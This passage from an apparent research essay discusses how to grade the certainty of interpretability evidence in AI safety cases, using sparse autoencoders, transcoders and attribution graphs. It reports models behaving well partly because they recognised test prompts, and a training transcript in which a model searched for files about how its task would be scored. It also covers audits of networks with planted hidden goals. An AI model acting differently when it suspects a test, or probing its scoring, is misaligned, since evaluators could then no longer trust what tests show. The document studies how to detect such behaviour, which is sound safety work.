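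The second result is weaker than it looks. The SAE transferred with little extra damage, but it wasn't very accurate to begin with. An added loss of 0.86, in the usual units, more than doubles the number of equally likely tokens the network is effectively choosing among. The researchers also measured both figures on ordinary web text, where a chat model should differ least from its base model.

*Gemma Scope* plausibly explains the good transfer by suggesting that fine-tuning may mostly change how strongly the network uses old features, while adding some chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, the base-model SAE should still find old features in the fine-tuned network, but it lacks the features that fine-tuning created, and their absence barely affects the loss. The missing features could include a mechanism or a bad habit learned during safety training.

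A feature's causal effect can also change while its activation pattern stays the same. When Anthropic compared versions of Mythos Preview, it found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training, which made changes in behaviour hard to explain. A low reconstruction error on the deployed network therefore supports the claim that a feature is present there, but doesn't show that steering it would have the same effect as in the earlier version. A developer who needs to show that has to repeat the intervention on the deployed network.

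In all of these transfer tests, the SAE came from an earlier network, but the activations came from the later one. The mismatch is greater when the activations also come from a different network. Anthropic ran the analyses in this part of the Mythos Preview card on various early versions of the model, and warns that the behaviours may not fully represent those of the final version.

### Small models and large ones

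Model size is another way for a stand-in network to differ. Mao and colleagues identified the features for extracting and retrieving facts in four sizes of Qwen-3, then removed them or multiplied their activations by five while the models ran the whole memory system. The table gives the share of facts recalled:

| Model | Unmodified | Features removed | Features multiplied by five |
|---|---|---|---|
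| 0.6B | 54.0% | 53.6% | 21.8% |
| 4B | 83.8% | 79.4% | 21.8% |
| 8B | 90.0% | 24.0% | 93.2% |
| 14B | 92.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |

The 14B model did slightly better without these features, and boosting them did not help it. Anyone who had studied only the 8B model would conclude that the features are essential and that boosting them helps. Mao and colleagues think larger models spread the work over more features, so a fixed number of features captures less of it.

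Some broader patterns did carry over. In both Qwen-3 and Gemma-3, features for deciding what to do with a memory had detectable effects in the smallest model tested, while features for extracting and retrieving facts had no detectable effects in models smaller than 4B. Findings about the general order in which mechanisms become detectable as models get larger may therefore need a smaller deduction than findings about what a particular intervention does. A rater could reasonably take off two levels for a finding about a particular intervention when the only evidence comes from a model of another size.

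The 4B result also shows how much the choice of outcome measure matters. Removing ten extraction features changed the probability of the next token by 0.70 more than removing random features did, the largest such effect in any of the models. But in the full system, removing the extraction and retrieval features lowered recall by only about four percentage points. The interventions weren't identical, but the strong effect on one token was a poor guide to performance on the task.

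### Evidence in system cards

Anthropic has used features as part of its evidence about specific models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes an SAE trained on one snapshot from post-training. Its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots, so Anthropic used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model. On prompts meant to tempt the model into misbehaving, features for fake, fictional and machine-generated content were more active in the final model. This raised the possibility that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the prompts as tests.

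Anthropic checked this directly in the final model. Without any intervention, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved on none of 100 such prompts, and on more than 80% it mentioned that it might be in a test. Anthropic inhibited, one at a time, ten features related to artificial situations and four directions found by comparing prompts. Most of these interventions left misbehaviour between 0 and 5%, but some raised it to as much as 8–9%. Inhibiting ten random features caused no misbehaviour. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of the prompts without any intervention.

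The comparison with random features makes this good evidence that the chosen directions can affect behaviour in these tests, but the evidence that they do so at their natural strength is much weaker. The features' normal activations predicted which responses would be misaligned only slightly better than chance. Anthropic measured this on the early snapshot because the final model so often mentioned being tested that the statistics would have been unreliable. It also chose the strength of the interventions ad hoc, to get the largest effect without making the model incoherent.

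A safety case could easily misuse the 8–9% figure as an upper limit on how often the model would misbehave if it thought the situation was real. Using it that way would require showing that the model no longer recognized the test at all after the intervention, which is an absence claim and needs a much larger discount. Anthropic instead concluded that it needed more realistic tests.

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic describes using features to look for problems during training. An automated system flagged transcripts on which a feature for something like deception reached the top 1% of a reference set. Claude sorted these into groups, and people read the most worrying ones. In one flagged transcript, the model was searching for files related to how its task would be scored. A mislabelled feature does little harm here, because anyone reading the transcript can see what the model did.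 The system provides much less evidence about transcripts it didn't flag, and Anthropic presents it as a useful monitoring tool, not as proof that the rest were harmless.

Anthropic has used attribution graphs more tentatively, saying in the Claude Opus 4.6 system card (2026) that it "experimented with" them, along with SAE features, as practical tools in its alignment assessment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists its analyses of the model's internals under the reliability of the alignment assessment, so they appear to serve mainly as a check on behavioural tests. Anthropic ran the evaluations in that card on the final snapshots unless it states otherwise, so they avoid the deduction for studying an earlier version.

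## Turning fidelity measures into a rating

A developer who has measured how well a replacement model fits the network still needs a rule for converting the result into a level of certainty. Researchers have proposed several ways to grade interpretability evidence, but most are based on something other than this fit.

### Existing grading schemes

The format closest to GRADE's comes from Lan and colleagues, who sketch in an appendix how software could give a circuit a letter grade. Their example grades one property, minimality: a circuit is minimal if researchers can't remove any part of it without harming its performance. The procedure has four steps:

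1. Researchers record which connections the circuit contains, how large it is, whether it does the task well enough, and how much performance drops when they remove each connection.
2. They enter these results into probabilistic soft logic, a system of weighted if-then rules in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1.
3. The system infers how critical each connection is and, from that, a minimality score for the whole circuit.
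4. A series of cut-offs, from 0.95 and 0.90 down to 0.60, turns the score into a grade between A and E.

A circuit that scored 0.92 would pass the 0.90 cut-off but not the 0.95 one. Lan and colleagues don't specify which letter grade goes with each cut-off, and they offer the example for others to adapt. Even an A would not solve the problem of approximating models, because a circuit can be perfectly minimal in a replacement model and have no counterpart in the deployed network.

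A second appendix describes a checklist of ten points, such as necessity, robustness on new data and comparison with random baselines. A language model reads the written explanation of a circuit and marks whether it provides evidence on each point. The toy example passes eight and fails two, because nobody had repeated the analysis with other random seeds or checked what happens when two parts tie for removal. The checklist assesses only the write-up, so a poor experiment could pass if it is described well.

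Lan and colleagues also imagine an audit of a model that flags possible heart attacks. The researchers' experiment is sound in most respects, and the auditors reproduce it, but it measures success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors compare the logits for "urgent" and "non-urgent" instead, several components that had looked important have little effect or the opposite effect. The auditors reject the central claim outright. GRADE would allow a milder verdict if the measure were imperfect but still informative.

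Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, propose something more like a discount. They place the method and the claim on a three-rung ladder (observation, intervention and counterfactual) and count how many rungs the claim is above the method. Attributing a behaviour to SAE features is observation, and switching components off is intervention. Wording such as "the network computes X" or "the circuit" puts a claim on the top rung. In a pilot study of 185 claims from 50 papers, annotated mostly by language models, 41.1% of the claims were one rung too high and 12.4% were two. Joshi and colleagues stress that this gap concerns wording and doesn't show that the findings are wrong. The ladder also doesn't distinguish an experiment on a transcoder feature from one on a neuron.

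*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes TRUST, a scheme with five tiers that demand progressively stronger independent evidence. The lowest tier requires, among other things, that explanations reflect the system's internal logic, and the highest requires that they lead to predictions which new real-world experiments confirm. But TRUST grades methods, and a transcoder that provides good evidence for one claim may provide almost none for another.

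Some schemes in neighbouring fields mention directness explicitly. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) sorts evidence about world models, which predict how an environment will change, into four classes from direct evidence to background evidence. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists directness as one of seven dimensions of support for a scientific claim, and compares its approach to medical evidence grading. Neither scheme specifies how far to rate down findings from approximating models, and schemes that do are hard to find.

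### An illustration with three claims

The following ratings are only an illustration of how GRADE's rules could apply, and nobody has validated them. Imagine a safety case that makes three claims about a deployed network:

- **Refusal:** suppressing a certain feature makes the network refuse harmful requests less often. The developer found the feature with a transcoder, suppressed it in the deployed network, and saw the change on prompts that had played no part in choosing it.
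- **Pathway:** the network answers a certain prompt in three steps. The evidence is an attribution graph with a replacement score of 0.61, and nobody has tested for knock-on effects.
- **Absence:** the network has no mechanism for deceiving its users. The developer examined the 1,000 SAE features that seemed most relevant to malicious behaviour, on a set of test conversations, and found none that contributed to deception.

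All three start at high certainty. GRADE's reason for starting observational studies lower doesn't apply here, because a developer can run the same network on the same prompt with and without a change. A graph also describes the local replacement model exactly. Starting at high certainty puts the whole gap between that model and the deployed network under indirectness, where readers can see it.

*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a review of how AI systems send different inputs to different components, is a partial precedent. It adapts GRADE to machine learning, starting descriptive findings at high and performance comparisons at low. Another rater could defensibly start the pathway and absence claims at low because neither rests on an intervention, but couldn't then take off another level for the missing interventions.

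The refusal claim loses no levels because the developer tested the deployed network, measured the behaviour that matters and used new prompts. The transcoder only helped to find the direction, so its flaws don't make the result less certain.

The developer might want to make the stronger claim that the feature represents harmful intent. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list four assumptions that researchers often make about SAEs: that the features are the network's own, that they don't split into simpler ones, that each stands for a single concept, and that together they cover everything causally relevant. The claim about harmful intent needs at least the third, while the refusal claim needs none of them, so the claim about harmful intent should lose one level unless the developer has tested the label.

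An experiment in *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how demanding that test should be. Language models answered multiple-choice questions that came with a sentence presenting a wrong option as an expert's conclusion, and then explained their answers. The sentence made the models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option, but their explanations seldom mentioned the sentence. Eftekharizadeh looked for a direction in the activations that encoded the named option during the explanation. In the strongest case, the direction predicted the option almost perfectly, and changing the activations along it had a clearly larger effect than changing them along a comparable random direction.

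Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels and fitted a new direction with the same procedure. The new direction reproduced 61–76% of the effect, so only 24–39% could depend on which option the sentence had named. A comparison with random directions alone would have missed this. The developer could run a similar control by shuffling the labels "harmful" and "harmless" on the prompts, choosing a feature in the same way as before, and checking that suppressing it has much less effect than suppressing the original feature. If so, and if the original feature's label also leads to correct predictions where rival labels lead to different ones, the level could be restored.

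**Pathway.** This claim loses two levels. One is for the 39% of the influence on the output that the graph can't trace back to the prompt through features. The pathway's own share may also be much smaller than 61%, because the replacement score adds up every path through features. If its three arrows have rescaled weights of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6, it carries

$$0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 \approx 0.25$$

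or a quarter of the total. Other paths carry 0.36, so a rater should ask for the pathway's own figure as well.

The rating loses the other level because the transcoder may take different steps from the network. Knock-on tests in the deployed network could restore that level. To restore the level lost for unexplained influence, the developer could run a prompt with a different answer, set only the pathway's features to their values from the original prompt, and check whether the network gives the original answer. If it did, the rest of the influence would probably not be needed to select that answer. Joshi and colleagues' ladder also suggests a gap of two rungs here, since a graph is observational evidence and "the network answers in three steps" is a claim about what the network computes.

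The claim of **absence** loses three levels. Two are for indirectness, because the SAE may have no feature for the mechanism and the test conversations may differ from real use. The third is for risk of bias in the search, because the developer chose features by their labels and could have missed relevant ones. Barez and colleagues give an almost identical hypothetical example, and point out that features with harmless-looking descriptions can still influence deceptive behaviour.

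A search that tested features by their causal effects, regardless of their labels, would restore the level lost for bias. The developer could restore one of the other two levels by running the same search on networks known to deceive and finding the mechanism there. The last level should not be restored as long as the claim covers every kind of deception on every input, because no set of tests can cover them all. Eftekharizadeh's rule for negative results is similar in that a failed test supports only the conclusion "not established" for the pathway tested.

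A smaller claim would be better. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) suggests comparative claims when developers can't quantify absolute safety, such as the claim that a system is at least as safe as its previous version. If the developer used the same SAE on both versions, some of the SAE's blind spots would affect both results equally, but it could still miss a mechanism that only the new version has.

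| Claim | Levels off | Result | Evidence that would restore a level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing the feature reduces refusals | None | High | None needed |
| The feature represents harmful intent | One, for the untested label | Moderate | A shuffled-label control and prompts that separate rival labels |
| The network answers in three steps | One for unexplained influence, one for untested steps | Low | Knock-on tests; transferring the pathway to another prompt |
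| No deceptive mechanism exists | Two for missing features and different inputs, one for the biased search | Very low | Finding known deception with the same search; testing features whatever their labels |

### Counting each fault once

The pathway claim's completeness score and the transcoder's reconstruction error both mostly measure how much the transcoder failed to explain. A rater who also took off a level for each could easily reach very low certainty for this claim as well, but would be counting much the same fault more than once. A rater can check for double counting by imagining one fault repaired. If the other would disappear with it, they are the same fault. A transcoder that reconstructed everything would score well on all three measures, so together they justify one deduction. It could still take the wrong steps, so the deduction for untested steps is separate.

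The same check works for an experiment that suppresses a feature with a multiplier of −5, chosen because it had the largest effect. Choosing the strength after seeing the results creates a risk of bias, and the evidence is also indirect because that strength never occurs in normal operation. Committing to −5 in advance would have removed the bias but not the indirectness.

The effect of random seeds is harder to classify, but the distinction Guyatt and colleagues draw between inconsistency and indirectness helps. If a developer trains several transcoders and they produce conflicting explanations, the conflict is inconsistency. If there is only one transcoder, nobody can check whether others would produce the same explanation, so this doubt belongs with the other reasons for indirectness.

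| Fault | Reason for rating down |
|---|---|
| The approximating model may take different steps | Indirectness |
| Retrained approximating models disagree | Inconsistency |
| The effect varies widely and the developer tested few prompts | Imprecision |
| The developer reported only the most favourable layer or strength | Risk of bias |
| The test prompts are unlike those in deployment | Indirectness |

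Some of these faults also affect studies that use no replacement model. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns that unstable estimates in circuit discovery can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. Unstable estimates are a problem of imprecision or inconsistency, not indirectness.

### Steps or a number

The replacement score measures a share of influence, not the chance that the graph is right, so it is unsuitable as a direct discount even though it lies between 0 and 1. Graphs that score 0.61 might identify the main pathway correctly 95% of the time or 40% of the time. Counting a finding from such a graph as 61% of a direct finding would wrongly imply that someone had measured this rate.

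*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) studies how much confidence a safety case can draw from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It notes that safety cases also cite interpretability findings, which lack comparable statistical treatment and would need their own model of how the evidence arises. Ideally, one could calculate the maximum confidence that each source of evidence supports, and a safety case that claimed more than its sources allowed would be unsound. The paper calls it doubtful that this would work for real safety cases, which mix numbers with qualitative arguments.

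Fixed thresholds create a further problem, because developers would have a reason to train towards the score. Suppose a regulator accepted any graph with a replacement score above 0.8. If a pathway has three steps and each gets 85% of its input from explained sources, the score is

$$0.85^3 \approx 0.61$$

and the graph fails. A cross-layer transcoder that merged the three steps into one would score 0.85 and pass. It would explain no more of each step's input, and its account of the mechanism would be worse. Developers wouldn't have to cheat for this to happen. A team that trained 20 transcoders and kept the one with the highest score would tend to select for shortcuts. The team could also raise the score by allowing more active features or choosing easier prompts.

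An auditor can make this harder by choosing the prompts after the developer has frozen the approximating model, and by relying partly on tests not used in training, such as tests of knock-on effects. Eftekharizadeh's study similarly fixed every measure, control and decision rule in advance and analysed each test set once.

One weakness of judging in steps is that raters disagree. Lin and Liu had two people code 30 interpretability papers from their titles and abstracts. The coders agreed on the type of causal claim in 80% of cases, but on whether the paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57%. Corrected for chance, their agreement on disclosure was 0.26, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Deciding whether to rate evidence down by one level or two is probably no easier.

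Steps still seem better for now than a multiplier such as 0.61, because readers can see the reason for each deduction and change the deduction if they disagree. The measured scores should appear next to the rating so that others can convert them differently once they know more.

### What calibration would need

A justified number would have to come from many cases in which researchers know both what the approximating model showed and what the network actually does. A rough calculation shows how many. If findings of a certain kind are right with probability $p$, estimating $p$ to within a margin $d$ at 95% confidence takes about

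$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

independent cases. For $p = 0.8$ and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 62. A table with three kinds of claim and four ranges of replacement score has 12 cells, so it would need about 740 cases.

Networks with known mechanisms could provide some of them. Lan and colleagues recommend InterpBench, a set of 86 partly synthetic transformers with known circuits, and Tracr, which compiles transformers with mechanisms known in advance. For calibration, a team could train transcoders on each network, trace graphs, write down the pathways, and only then compare them with the true circuit. The team would record each pathway's replacement score and whether the pathway was correct. One network could provide several pathways, but these wouldn't be independent, so 86 networks would fill only a small part of the table.

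They also recommend MIB, a benchmark that compares how well different methods locate circuits and causal variables on standard tasks. Its leaderboards use private test data, which makes it harder to train towards the score. But for calibration, a rater needs to know how often a particular kind of finding is right. A ranking of methods doesn't show this, because the best method on a leaderboard could still be wrong half the time.

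Results from such networks would also be indirect evidence about a commercial language model. Sanchez and Yu accept tests with known answers only if the setting is realistic. They also want methods tested on at least dozens of diverse tasks, whereas interpretability researchers have often used a handful. Barez and colleagues list shared benchmarks with known circuits as an open problem, and consider it unsettled whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth.

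Audits of networks with planted behaviours are more useful for absence claims, because they measure how often a search misses something that is there. Suppose auditors using an SAE find the planted goal in 27 of 30 networks. Their observed miss rate is 10%, but with so few networks the true rate could be as high as about 27%. The auditors would also need to search networks with no planted goal to measure how often they raise false alarms.

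*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) cites an alignment-auditing benchmark and a demonstration with a planted saboteur as signs that researchers can already gather mechanistic evidence for narrow claims when laboratories cooperate. It is still an open question whether outsiders with a legal right of access could reproduce such evidence. The paper also warns against treating "the probe reproduced" as "the property is verified".

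Audits of this kind show whether the auditors found the behaviour, but usually not whether they explained it correctly, because the people who planted the goal don't know which features the network uses to pursue it. The audits could therefore be used to calibrate the absence claim but not the pathway claim. The miss rate for planted goals may also be lower than the rate for goals that arise during ordinary training.
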